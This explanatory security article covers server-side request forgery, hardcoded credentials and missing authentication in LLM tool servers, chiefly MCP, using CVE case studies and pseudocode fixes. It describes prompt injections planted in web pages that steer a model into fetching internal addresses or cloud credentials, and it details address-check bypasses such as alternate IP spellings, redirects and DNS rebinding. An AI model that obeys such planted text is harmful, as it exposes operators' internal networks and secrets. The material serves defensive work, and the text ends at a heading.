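# Server-side request forgery, hardcoded credentials and missing authentication in LLM tool integrations

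## What are these three weaknesses, and where do they sit in an LLM tool?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To read a web page, query a database or send an email, it needs a tool integration, which is software that lets the model call an outside program or service. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), hardcoded credentials and missing authentication are old weaknesses of networked software that recur in these integrations. SSRF lets an outsider choose where a server sends network requests. A hardcoded credential is a password, key or token written into code or a distributed file, where other people can read it. Missing authentication means a sensitive function runs for anyone who can reach it.

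Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. Agent frameworks, older plugin systems and agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to perform a task) can contain the same faults.

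### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is a connector inside the host that links it to a server, and the host creates one client for each server. In an example from the MCP documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code runs one client for the server of the error-tracking service Sentry and another for a server that reads local files.

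Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The call then runs like this:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the inputs and their types. The host merges the lists from all its servers and shows them to the model.
2. The model picks a tool by comparing the user's request with the descriptions.
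3. The model writes the arguments, here the address of the page.
4. The host intercepts this output, and the client sends it to the server as a structured message with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server runs the function behind the tool, known as its handler, and returns a result.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it before writing its next piece of text.

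The checks in this sequence mostly test form. A schema can require an address to be a string, and the model's argument will usually comply, but an internal address also passes that check. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP standardises the format of a call but doesn't enforce privilege boundaries on what the handler then does.

The message also doesn't establish who sent it. Until July 2026, a client and server opened with a handshake. The current version of the protocol drops both the handshake and the session, so each request is independent and carries the client's name, version and capabilities. The client fills in those fields itself, so a server can use them to check compatibility but not to verify identity.

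A person may also be able to block a tool call. The current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, so an application can leave out the approval step and still follow the protocol.

### Whose machine, whose identity

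A handler can do whatever its process can do, so it matters where the server runs.

A local server is a process on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (the stdio transport). *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes such a server as running under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and process environment (which often holds keys and tokens). Other machines cannot connect to the server, but its outgoing requests can reach whatever the user's machine can reach, including the home router or, over an office connection, the employer's internal sites.

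A remote server accepts requests over a network, using the HTTP transport, and usually serves many clients. It runs on a machine inside a cloud provider's network, with the identity and secrets its operator gave it. Padilla notes that popular hosting platforms give each deployment a public hostname and require no authentication of their own. Unless the programmer adds a check, any computer on the internet can call the tools. The caller doesn't have to be an AI application, because "an MCP server is a web API", as stated in *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from the web security software maker PortSwigger.

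A server on the user's own machine can also use the HTTP transport, and then other programs on that machine can call it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can sometimes reach such a server through a web page in the user's browser. It recommends using stdio for local servers, or requiring a token if the server must use HTTP.

### The three definitions

Security reviewers label types of weakness with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue listed all three weaknesses before LLM tools existed.

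MITRE's *CWE-918* defines **server-side request forgery** as a weakness in which a server receives a URL from another component and retrieves its contents without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. The entry dates from 2013 and cites 2008 work on web portals. MITRE now labels the weakness "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology, though this label is not a count of cases, and leaves its prevalence in ordinary web servers undetermined.

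The forged request is valuable to an attacker because it comes from the organisation's own server, so a firewall that would block a stranger lets it through. Behind the firewall there are often services with weak or no access control, because their owners rely on the network to keep strangers out. The protocol's security guidance lists databases and administration panels on the machine itself or on private addresses. Even a failed request can help an attacker, since the error message may show which machines and services exist.

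Cloud machines can usually reach a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which provides information about the machine making the request. A program running on the machine can also request temporary credentials from the service and use them to act in the operator's cloud account, so the operator does not have to store a permanent key on the machine. Routers do not forward traffic to this address, so an outsider cannot contact the service directly but can reach it through a server that fetches any URL it receives. If the service responds, the outsider may gain the server's own cloud permissions, although some configurations require more than a plain request before they issue credentials.

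**Hardcoded credentials** are catalogued as CWE-798, an entry that dates from February 2010, according to CVE Find's *CWE-798 Details*. MITRE's *CWE-798* distinguishes an inbound form, in which a program checks callers against a fixed password in its code, from an outbound form, in which the program contains the credential it uses to log in to another system. Tool integrations exist largely to connect to other services, so the outbound form is more likely in them. Every copy of the program then contains the same credential, and anyone who obtains a copy can extract it. One of MITRE's examples is the Stuxnet worm, which exploited a fixed database password in an industrial control system.

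**Missing authentication** is listed in MITRE's *CWE-306* as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". It covers a product that does not check who is calling before it runs a function that needs a provable identity or consumes significant resources. CVE Find's *CWE-306 Details* dates it to July 2006 and includes the catalogue's observation that developers sometimes secure a system's main channel, then open a second one that they assume is private. For example, a company may require a login for its website but connect the same database to an MCP server that requires none. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, which the protocol's rules have always allowed.

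### A tool with all three

The following pseudocode shows an imaginary server with one tool, which fetches a web page and uses a paid outside service to turn the page into plain text.

```
 1  API_KEY = "EXAMPLE-KEY"        # for the paid conversion service
 2
 3  tool fetch_page(url):
 4      "Fetch a web page and return its text."
 5      page = http_get(url)
 6      text = convert_to_text(page, API_KEY)
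 7      return text
 8
 9  server = mcp_server(tools = [fetch_page])
10  server.listen(address = "0.0.0.0", port = 8000)
```

The SSRF is on line 5, where the handler passes `url` to the HTTP library unchanged. The description on line 4 refers to web pages, but no code restricts the tool to the public web, so it would also send requests to the metadata service. Line 7 then returns the response to the caller.

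Line 1 contains the hardcoded credential, which is the outbound kind. If the author publishes this file, a stranger can use the key to access the conversion service at the author's expense.

Missing authentication is harder to point to in the code because it is the absence of a check. The address `0.0.0.0` on line 10 tells the server to accept connections on every network interface, so it can be reached from the office network, and from the internet too if the machine has a public address. The server then runs the fetch on line 5 without checking who is calling. Listening on every interface and failing to authenticate are separate mistakes, and each makes the other worse. If the author changed the address to `127.0.0.1`, which only the machine itself can reach, far fewer callers could get in, but the server would still not check them.

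Fixing one of these lines does not fix the others. If the server required a login, an authorised user's assistant could still request an internal address. The server would still run `fetch_page` for strangers if the key were moved out of the source, and its operator would still pay for each conversion.

The documentation of a real fetching server, reproduced in Glama's *Fetch MCP Server*, warns that the server can access local and internal addresses and "may represent a security risk". Whether that is a fault or a documented feature depends on how one interprets "expected destination" in MITRE's definition. A developer who tests websites on a laptop may want a tool that reads local addresses, but a company that offers the same tool to the public almost certainly does not. Researchers have to decide which cases are vulnerabilities before they count them. Sun and colleagues, for example, do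 not treat a tool as vulnerable for performing the privileged operation it was built to perform, such as running commands in the case of a shell tool.

### What the model changes

In a conventional web application, an attacker who wants to exploit line 5 must send the URL to the server. In an LLM tool, the attacker doesn't have to, because the model writes the argument using everything in its context, which can include the user's request, tool descriptions, uploaded documents and pages it fetched earlier. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, concludes that anyone who controls any of this text can influence what the agent does without touching its code.

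A user might ask for a summary of a public page whose author has added a sentence telling AI assistants that the full version is at an internal address. If the model follows the suggestion, it calls `fetch_page` again with that address. The server receives a well-formed request from a legitimate user's client, so a login check would allow it. This can also happen on a local server that uses stdio, even though the page's author could not have connected to that server.

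Programmers who write handlers tend to assume that the host has vetted the arguments. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, argues that this assumption often fails in practice and that servers must treat every argument as untrusted. The document is a non-binding individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but its reasoning on this point is hard to fault because the server cannot determine which words in the conversation produced a given URL.

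The route is less reliable for the attacker than a direct request, because the model may choose a different tool, or recognise a hostile argument and refuse or rewrite it. Sun and colleagues found both obstacles serious enough to build a system that automatically rephrases prompts until one gets through.

Whatever line 7 of the example returns also enters the model's context. If that is a credential from the metadata service, the model can repeat it in an answer or pass it to another tool. Any instructions in a returned page can influence the next tool call. The NSA therefore recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review.

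### Prompt injection is a different fault

The sentence planted in the web page is a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a model's input to make the model act on their behalf. It works because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a model cannot reliably distinguish the data it retrieves from commands it should obey. MITRE's catalogue lists prompt injection as CWE-1427. Among the observed cases of SSRF, MITRE includes an LLM framework in which an injected prompt could force the service to retrieve data from an arbitrary URL. MITRE classes this case as a chain, in which one weakness leads to another.

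Either fault can occur alone. A person on the same office network could call `fetch_page` directly with an internal address, which would be SSRF without a model or injected text. An email tool with no bugs will still send a message the user never wanted if an injected instruction causes the model to write one.

The two problems are also fixed in different places. Shen and colleagues assign prompt injection to the host, which has to isolate untrusted content from instructions, and they group SSRF with the traditional web vulnerabilities that careful server code prevents. The developer of the example can therefore add a sound destination check at line 5 without waiting for a model that resists every injected instruction. The check protects the internal network whether the URL came from the user, a hostile page or a stranger calling port 8000.

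## How does a tool call become a server-side request forgery?

Security analysts trace a fault like the one on line 5 of the example from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that can do harm if an outsider controls its input. They call a route between the two a taint path if data can follow it without passing an adequate check. In `fetch_page`, the sink is `http_get`. The source can be any text in the model's context, since the model generates the value of `url` from that context.

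### From a planted sentence to an internal address

Take the earlier case of a public page with a planted sentence that points to an internal address, and suppose the example server runs on a cloud machine. The data travels as follows:

1. The first call is ordinary. `http_get` downloads the page, and line 7 returns its text to the model with the planted sentence included.
2. The model follows the suggestion and writes a second call to `fetch_page`, with the internal address as its argument.
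3. The client sends the call to the server, and the argument satisfies the schema.
4. The handler passes the string to `http_get`. The HTTP library splits it into a host and a path, looks up the host's numerical address if the host is a name, opens a connection and sends the request.
5. The internal service receives a request from a machine on its own network and answers it.
6. Line 6 sends the answer to the outside conversion service, so a copy leaves the network before the model has read anything.
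7. Line 7 returns the converted text to the model.

VulnCheck, a company that catalogues vulnerabilities, describes the same path in a published fetching server with a gap in its address check. Anyone who could influence what the model requested could bring internal responses into the model's context.

How much an attacker gains depends partly on whether they see the response. An attacker who calls port 8000 directly receives it immediately. An attacker who works through a web page does not, because the response goes into someone else's conversation and another tool call would have to send it out. Security testers call a forged request "blind" if the attacker never sees the response. Such a request can still do damage if the internal service acts on it.

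### Where the check belongs

A check would naturally go between lines 4 and 5, before the handler calls `http_get`, but at that point the program has only the URL's text. The HTTP library looks up the numerical address while line 5 is running, and a domain's owner can point it at any address, including a private one. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026), the `web_url_read` tool in the mcp-searxng server compared the hostname with a list of forbidden names and addresses but didn't look up the hostname's address, so a domain that pointed to an internal machine passed the check.

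Syed's proposal therefore requires servers to check the numerical address when they connect. If the server follows redirects (replies that send a client on to a different URL), it must check each new destination too. In the example, the check would sit inside `http_get`, after the name lookup and before the request leaves the machine. Syed also recommends restricting the server's outgoing connections in the operating system or container, so that a mistake in the code doesn't expose the internal network.

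Another advantage of checking at the point of connection is that it works however the address got into the program, whether as a complete URL in the tool's arguments or in some other way.

### A URL in the arguments

The package auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that lets AI assistants read pages behind a login, has the same fault as the example. GitLab's May advisory, *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), describes two of the server's tools that accepted any URL. `auth_fetch` returned the page to the caller. `download_media` saved responses to a folder the caller could also choose, so an attacker could have the server write an internal response to a place where another program on the same machine could read it.

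The advisory also explains why a model would be easy to steer towards these tools. According to the description that models see, the fetching tool "MUST be used instead of Fetch/web_fetch when the page requires login". The developer presumably wrote this to help models choose the right tool, but it also means that a planted sentence only has to mention a page that requires login to give the model a reason to call the tool.

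Version 3.0.1 added an address check, although OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* records that it missed one way of writing the machine's own address.

Tools that fetch pages through a real browser can expose more than tools that use a plain HTTP library. Syed cites a public report about playwright-mcp, Microsoft's browser-automation server. Such a server may have access to the user's browser profile, which can contain active logins. An internal site that rejects anonymous requests might accept a request made with those logins.

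### A path or an endpoint in the arguments

A tool can be vulnerable even if the model never supplies a host. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases includes a general component for calling web services. The operator sets the address of the service, and the tool call can supply part of the path.

NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains how a caller could still change the destination. The Toolbox cleaned its inputs, but its HTTP client followed redirects and didn't check the addresses it connected to. If the operator's own service had an open redirect (a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in the link), a crafted path could send the Toolbox through it to an internal address. An allowlist of permitted destinations would not help if it covered only the first request, because that request goes to the right host. The fault affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated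 its severity at 8.0 out of 10.

Other tools take the base address of a service from the caller. CKAN is open-source software for running data portals, and each portal has its own address, so a CKAN client must be given the address of the portal to contact. The tools of one client, ckan-mcp-server, take this address in a parameter called `base_url`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) reports that tools including a dataset search and a query tool sent requests to whatever address the parameter contained. A reviewer looking for tools that fetch pages could easily overlook these tools, because their names suggest searches.

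### A URL inside fetched data

A tool call can lead to server-side request forgery even if it contains no URL. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, has an official MCP server for the national open-data platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that this server fetched URLs that came with the data.

Glama's listing for *datagouv-mcp* helps explain how this could happen. Every file in a dataset has a metadata record with a title, a format, a size and a URL. The changelog that Glama reproduces mentions a tool named `download_and_parse_data`. Such a tool can take a file's identifier, look up the record and download from the URL it finds there. Whoever filled in the record then chooses the destination, even though the tool's argument is harmless.

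Neither checking the arguments nor having a user read each call before approving it would catch this. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because anyone who can publish a dataset could put an internal address in the record and wait for someone to ask about the file.

### A file link from a chat client

Chat applications often let users attach files, and a message may contain a link to a file that a server has to download. The Laravel AI SDK, a library for building AI features with the web framework Laravel, downloaded such files without checking the links. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the fault was in two adapters that connect the library to common chat interfaces. Anyone who could call a chat endpoint built on either adapter could send a link to an internal address. The server would download the response and give it to the model as an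 attachment, and the model might include it in its reply.

This is SSRF in an LLM integration, but it involves no tool call. The request goes out before the model makes any decision, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not prevent it. Applications were affected only if they exposed an adapter to untrusted clients. Both adapters first appeared in version 1.0.0, and version 1.0.1 fixed both.

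An unrelated team made the same mistake in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents. The security company Corgea found that the exposure depended on which company's model an application used. With one of the integrations for Google's models, the framework could download almost any type of linked file, but with Anthropic's models it downloaded only plain-text documents. This is probably because some model providers fetch linked files themselves, while others need to be sent the contents. Switching models could therefore make an application more exposed, even if the rest of its code stayed the same.

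### OAuth discovery

So far the party at risk has been the operator of a server. With OAuth, the client can be at risk from the server it connects to. OAuth is the standard by which a user grants an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. A client that meets a new remote server doesn't know where its users log in, so it has to find out. The penetration tester Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, describes the process:

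1. The client connects, and the server refuses the request with a reply that contains the URL of a metadata document.
2. The client downloads the document, which names an authorization server, the service where users log in.
3. The client contacts the authorization server for its own metadata, which lists the addresses for the rest of the login.

The client receives all these addresses from outside. A malicious MCP server can put an internal address in its first reply, and the client will request it before any tool has run. The malicious server can also supply a normal document that names an internal machine as the authorization server, and the client then makes the forged request one step later.

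A client in a desktop application sends the request from the user's machine, while a web-based assistant sends it from the service's backend, which probably runs in a cloud. The attack is normally blind because the response goes to the client, not the malicious server. Belt adds that detailed logs may record the response, including credentials.

Belt found the fault in the official Python and TypeScript development kits. The Python kit checked that the metadata matched the server, but only after it had sent the request and downloaded the document. Belt reported the problem to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. Belt published the findings before a fix was public.

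The same fault occurred in mcp-security, an authorization library for the Java framework Spring AI. The security company Rapid7 lists it as CVE-2026-45609, with a severity of 6.5. Before version 0.1.9, the library didn't check whether discovery URLs were malicious or led into the internal network. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41691*, these URLs could come from either an MCP server or an authorization server. Only installations with dynamic client registration were vulnerable. This OAuth feature lets an unknown application register itself automatically, so a client can begin a login with a server that nobody has configured in advance.

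ToolHive runs MCP servers inside containers to limit what they can reach, but its discovery code ran outside the container. OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54* reports that a malicious remote server could therefore make the host machine fetch internal URLs. The project already had code for blocking private addresses, but the discovery requests didn't go through it.

Authorization servers have a similar problem with unknown clients. In one registration method, a client identifies itself with a URL, which the server fetches to learn about the client. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious client could use this to make the server send requests to private administration pages.

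### Isn't a fetch tool supposed to fetch any URL?

A developer could argue that many of these cases are not faults, because a fetch tool is meant to retrieve any URL it receives, including an internal address. The MCP project accepts no vulnerability reports about its own Fetch server, but for a different reason. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes Fetch and the other servers in its collection as educational examples that are not ready for production. The warning is fair, but developers build their own servers from these examples and may copy the unchecked request.

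The objection is weak for tools with a narrow purpose. GitLab's advisory on the CKAN client notes that software for reading a data portal has no legitimate reason to contact a cloud metadata service or internal network services. The same applies to a tool that searches documentation or calls one company's API.

Some developers need a general fetch tool to open local pages, but the tool can still block private addresses by default. Hungerford (2025), in *Add host allowlisting and IP blocking to Fetch server*, proposed that the MCP project's Fetch server refuse private addresses unless the user starts it with an option that permits them. Developers who test local sites would have to change one setting, and all other users would be protected automatically.

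Even this default would be wrong for some tools. The MCP server for Burp Suite, a program for testing website security, has a tool for sending arbitrary requests. Testers often examine internal sites, so blocking internal addresses would defeat much of the tool's purpose. Vulners' *PortSwigger Web Security* nevertheless records a vulnerability in the server, because a malicious website could connect to it on the tester's machine and use the tool. Checking the destination of requests would have been the wrong fix, since the fault was in who could call the tool.

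### Mohiuddin's prediction and the five fixes

Most of these projects come from different developers and use different programming languages. In May 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argued that the fault recurs because it is structural. He predicted that, if so, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it.

His proposal, from June, gives a reason to expect this. Servers rely on the host to vet arguments, and the host relies on servers to limit what their tools can do, so each side can leave the check to the other. The proposal also blames the MCP specification, which it says has no binding security requirements. That claim is too strong, because Rapid7's entry on Spring AI refers to mandatory SSRF protections in the protocol's security specifications, and Belt cites a binding rule about where the metadata document must be. However, those rules concern OAuth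 discovery, so they would not have required the developer of `fetch_page` to check line 5.

In October, Stanciuc reported Mohiuddin's announcement that five organisations had fixed SSRF faults he had found in their MCP servers:

- Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges to its Toolbox, along with protection against changes to a domain's address after the check.
- Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts.
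- DINUM fixed the server for France's open-data platform.
- The city government of Tangerang in Indonesia fixed its server.
- JPMorgan Chase fixed a server that searches documentation.

He also said that five servers of the US federal government still had open findings, including one for Veterans Affairs claims.

JPMorgan's server, the most informative of the five, had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. Someone on the project had evidently seen the need for a check, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the flaw. ToolHive's developers similarly left their discovery requests outside the existing protection. In both projects, developers had to remember to apply the check to each new outgoing request. Sending every request through a single HTTP client that applies the check would make this unnecessary.

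JPMorgan adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL. Someone introduced the fault while changing that project's code.

### What five cases can establish

Mohiuddin wrote that seeing the same mistake from a large cloud company, a bank and a national government was "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The cases do show that unrelated teams make the same mistake. Google's advisory credits him and confirms the most detailed of the five cases, but much of what is known about the other four comes from his own account.

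The five cases don't show how common the fault is. Mohiuddin was looking for it, and five findings mean little without the number of servers he examined that didn't have it. He also chose which organisations to examine, and well-known organisations aren't a representative sample.

People other than Mohiuddin have also reported the fault, which strengthens the evidence that it recurs. Hussam Abdulfatah reported the Laravel fault, and Mohiuddin's June proposal cites several public reports about the Fetch server and playwright-mcp that he didn't file. These reports don't establish a rate either.

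It is less clear whether MCP contributes to the problem. SSRF was common long before MCP, and in October 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE listed 6,723 SSRF entries (CWE-918) across software of all kinds. If unrelated teams have always made this mistake, Mohiuddin's prediction would have come true even if MCP had no effect.

LLM software had this fault before Anthropic published MCP in 2024. The LLM framework among MITRE's SSRF cases was LangChain, and that case dates from 2023. Another LangChain entry from that year, CVE-2023-46229, concerns a document loader that collects a website's text by following its links. The loader could follow a link from an outside site to an internal server, the same route as in the French data platform. LangChain has changed a great deal since then, but these cases show that the fault came with letting LLM software fetch URLs, whichever protocol carried the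 request.

MCP may still make the fault more frequent by making such tools easy to build and copy. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that SSRF becomes common once servers commonly fetch a URL and convert the result, because developers copy whatever is easiest. On this view, "structural" means that many people write the same few lines and the usual tools don't add the check for them. The cases fit that description well. To show that MCP servers are more likely to have the fault than ordinary web services that fetch URLs, researchers would need to apply the same test to a sample of each.

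## Why do address checks fail, and what stops the request?

The obvious repair for the example server is to inspect the URL before requesting it:

```
tool fetch_page(url):
    if url does not start with "http://" or "https://": refuse
    if url contains "localhost", "127.0.0.1" or "169.254.169.254": refuse
    page = http_get(url)
    ...
```

The first test blocks other kinds of URL, such as `file://`, which could make the server read its own disk. It doesn't stop SSRF, because the URLs of internal services usually start with `http://` too. Some published tools had only this test. *CVE-2026-65056 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes version 0.1.7 of mcp-webresearch, an MCP server for online research. Its `visit_page` tool checked only the protocol before opening the URL in a browser on the server. A prompt injection could therefore send the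 browser to a cloud metadata service and bring credentials into the model's context. VulnCheck rated the vulnerability's severity 8.3 out of 10.

A month later, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded the same gap in a tool called `get-html-skeleton`. According to *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), the tool relied on a function named `isValidHttpUrl`, which checked that a URL was valid, but a valid URL can still lead to an internal machine.

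The second test checks the destination, but only as text. The same address can be written in several ways, a public name can resolve to a private address, and a permitted page can redirect to a forbidden one. Even a correct name lookup can be out of date by the time the request is sent.

### One address, several spellings

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. People normally write it as four bytes separated by dots, but many programs also accept the whole number in decimal or hexadecimal. For `127.0.0.1` the number is 127 × 2²⁴ + 1, or 2130706433. A URL with that number as its host can reach the machine making the request without containing any of the forbidden strings.

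IPv6, the newer and longer address format, has reserved forms that contain an IPv4 address. One is `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, which a program may also write as `::ffff:7f00:1`, since 7f is hexadecimal for 127. The address check that auth-fetch-mcp added in version 3.0.1 failed on this form. INCIBE's entry on the fault explains that the check looked for an IPv4 address in dotted notation. The URL parser in Node.js, the JavaScript runtime, had already rewritten the address in hexadecimal, so the check didn't recognise it.

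The coding agent Codeep had the same bug. Codeep's *v3.3.3* (2026), the notes for a September security release, describes a more durable fix. The program now classifies addresses by their bytes, so the way an address is spelled no longer affects the check.

Checks also fail when they parse a URL differently from the HTTP client. A URL puts an IPv6 address in square brackets. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026), the check in the server mcp-fetch left the brackets on, so the function for recognising addresses didn't recognise the address and the tests for private addresses never ran. The program then looked up the bracketed text as a domain name, found no addresses and reported the URL as safe. The HTTP client removed the brackets and connected. Refusing the URL when the lookup found no addresses would have blocked this request despite the parsing bug.

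### Names and redirects

As in the mcp-searxng case, an attacker can point a domain at a private address instead of using an unusual spelling of the address. Open-WebSearch, an MCP server for searching and reading the web, had no defence against this before version 2.1.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42260* (2026) reports that the server did not look up domain names or recognise bracketed addresses, and that it returned the internal response to the caller.

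A redirect gets past a check that examines only the first URL. Codeep's `fetch_url` tool checked the URL the model asked for, then let the download program curl follow redirects without checking them. A public page could redirect the request to the user's machine, the home network or a cloud metadata service. The tool ran without asking the user, so a sentence planted in any file or page the agent read was enough to trigger the request.

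Another Codeep feature, `@web`, did check redirects, but only the last address in the chain, after requesting all the earlier ones. This still allows blind SSRF, because an internal service in the middle of the chain receives its request, and may act on it, before the check begins.

### DNS rebinding

Suppose the developer now looks up the name and tests the resulting address before calling `http_get`. The library will look up the name again when it connects. DNS rebinding exploits the interval between the two lookups:

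1. The attacker registers a domain and runs its name server, the machine that answers lookups for it. Each answer includes a lifetime, which tells other computers how long they may reuse it. The attacker sets this close to zero.
2. The tool receives a URL on that domain. The handler looks up the name, gets a public address and approves it.
3. `http_get` looks up the name a moment later. The first answer has expired, so the question goes back to the attacker's name server, which now returns a private address.
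4. The library connects to the internal service.

The URL stays the same throughout, so nothing in a log of the tool's arguments would look odd. Rebinding takes more work than a redirect because the attacker needs a name server and the right timing, and some systems cache DNS answers for longer than their stated lifetime. An attacker who can call the tool directly can keep trying, but one who relies on a planted sentence has to get the model to make each new attempt.

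An example from outside AI is Fedify, a library for building decentralised social networks, which the social-media server Hollo uses. According to Hollo's security notice, Fedify checked that a name resolved only to public addresses, then let the HTTP client resolve it again. The second lookup could return a private address. Redirects and links to alternative versions of a document had the same gap. On Node.js, the fix restricts connections to addresses that passed the check.

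To prevent DNS rebinding, the client has to connect to the same address that the program tested. Repeating the lookup at every redirect is not enough. A plugin for LM Studio, an application for running language models on one's own computer, tests each redirect and every address a name resolves to, but according to a comment in LM Studio's *src/util/safeFetch.ts*, this "does NOT fully close" DNS rebinding.

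### A check that holds

The following function does that. In the example server, line 5 would become `page = safe_get(url)`.

```
function safe_get(url):
    repeat up to 5 times:
        parts = parse(url)
        if parts.scheme is not "http" or "https": refuse

        addresses = resolve(parts.host)
        if addresses is empty: refuse
        for each address in addresses:
            if not is_public(address): refuse

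        reply = send_request(parts,
                             connect_to = addresses[0],
                             follow_redirects = no,
                             use_proxy = no)
        if reply is not a redirect: return reply
        url = full URL of the redirect target
    refuse
```

The function parses each URL once and uses the result for both the check and the request, so they always use the same host. `resolve` returns addresses as bytes. If the host is already a number, `resolve` converts it to bytes, however the caller wrote it.

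A hostname can have several addresses, and an HTTP library may try the next if one fails, so the loop refuses the request if any address is private. `connect_to` then tells the client which address to use, so the client does not need to look up the hostname again. The request must still carry the original hostname, because a web server may host many sites at one address and an HTTPS client has to compare the certificate with the hostname.

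With automatic redirects off, the tool can put each new URL through the same tests as the first. Codeep's fix does this and limits the whole chain to 30 seconds. Yaw Labs' fetch-mcp server also rechecks each redirect, according to its package listing on Socket. It looks up the hostname once per redirect, tests every address and connects to the tested one.

A developer who handles redirects in their own code also has to drop login headers when a redirect leads to another host, which the HTTP library may have done automatically. Otherwise a public site could redirect the tool to an attacker's server and collect the credentials. *Fetch Tool*, Docker's documentation for a tool in its agent software, describes removing every header the operator configured when the host changes.

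Most of the remaining difficulty is in `is_public`. *Day 14* (wycats, 2026) describes building a product that fetches any URL a user pastes. The program blocks thirteen IPv4 ranges and three IPv6 forms that can contain an IPv4 address. In wycats's view, leaving out those three forms would make the thirteen IPv4 entries worthless. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises developers not to write this validation by hand, because custom parsers often miss such encodings.

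Libraries can have flaws too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-144579* (2026), published on 4 December, reports a way to bypass the "safe" redirect mode of the HTTP library curl_cffi in versions 0.15.0 to 0.17.0, with a severity score of 9.2. A maintained library is still the better choice, because one fix can protect every program that updates it.

The history of mcp-fetch-server shows how hard it is to get address checks right by repeated patching. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025) records that attackers could bypass the server's validation of private addresses. The security company Snyk lists all versions before 1.1.0 as affected in *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reports another SSRF fault, beginning with version 1.1.0, in the functions `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`.

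The second name suggests that the developers knew they had to test the resolved address, which puts them well ahead of mcp-webresearch. Their server still received a score of 9.2, and users had to upgrade to version 1.2.0. OffSeq had no evidence of attacks as of 2 December. When a reviewer finds a validator in the code, someone still has to test it with awkward inputs.

### Requests that bypass the function

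Even a perfect `safe_get` would not fully repair mcp-webresearch, because that server opens pages in a browser. The handler receives only the first URL. The browser then looks up hostnames and follows redirects itself, and loads images, scripts and embedded pages from URLs that the page supplies. wycats therefore sends browser traffic through a filtering proxy, which makes connections for the browser and refuses forbidden ones.

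An agent that can run shell commands has another way around an address check. Codeep also applied its check to curl commands, but several curl options make it connect somewhere other than the URL's host. Codeep now checks or refuses those options. By default, its `execute_command` tool asks the user before running a command, which helps, but the user may not realise that an obscure option changes the destination. Other programs on the machine can also open connections, and a check written for curl doesn't cover them.

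### Allowlists and blocklists

`is_public` is a blocklist, so it permits everything except the ranges it lists. If the author forgets a range, requests to it succeed. For example, the AI agent OpenClaw failed to block four special-purpose IPv6 ranges before version 2026.3.28 (GCVE, 2026). The GCVE entry classifies the fault as CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

Published lists disagree about which addresses to block. Internet providers share addresses in the range `100.64.0.0/10` among customers, and the private-network service Tailscale assigns addresses from it to its users' machines. According to wycats, some clouds also use the range internally. Codeep and fetch-mcp block it, but the lists in Docker's documentation and MCP's security guidance omit it, so a developer who copied either list could leave a company's Tailscale machines exposed.

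An allowlist is safer than a blocklist when an attacker writes an address in a form the tool doesn't recognise. The address matches no entry, so a tool with an allowlist refuses the request, while one with a blocklist sends it. Docker's fetch tool lets an operator list either allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both. It compares the entries with the URL as text and doesn't recognise decimal or hexadecimal spellings of an address. Docker therefore tells operators who want to block an address to list its other spellings too, or to block it at the network level.

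An entry for `example.com` in Docker's tool covers `docs.example.com` but not `badexample.com`, although both end in `example.com`. If a program checked only the ending, anyone could register a domain that matched.

A tool that uses an allowlist of names still needs the address test. A permitted name can resolve to a private address, either by mistake or because someone has taken over its DNS records, and a permitted site can redirect the request elsewhere. Docker's tool checks each redirect target against the list and separately tests the resolved address when it connects.

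The choice between the lists depends mainly on whether the operator can name the destinations in advance. The operator can do this easily for a tool that searches one company's documentation and feasibly for a client that reads a few data portals, but cannot do it for `fetch_page`, which has to accept any public site.

### Defences outside the program

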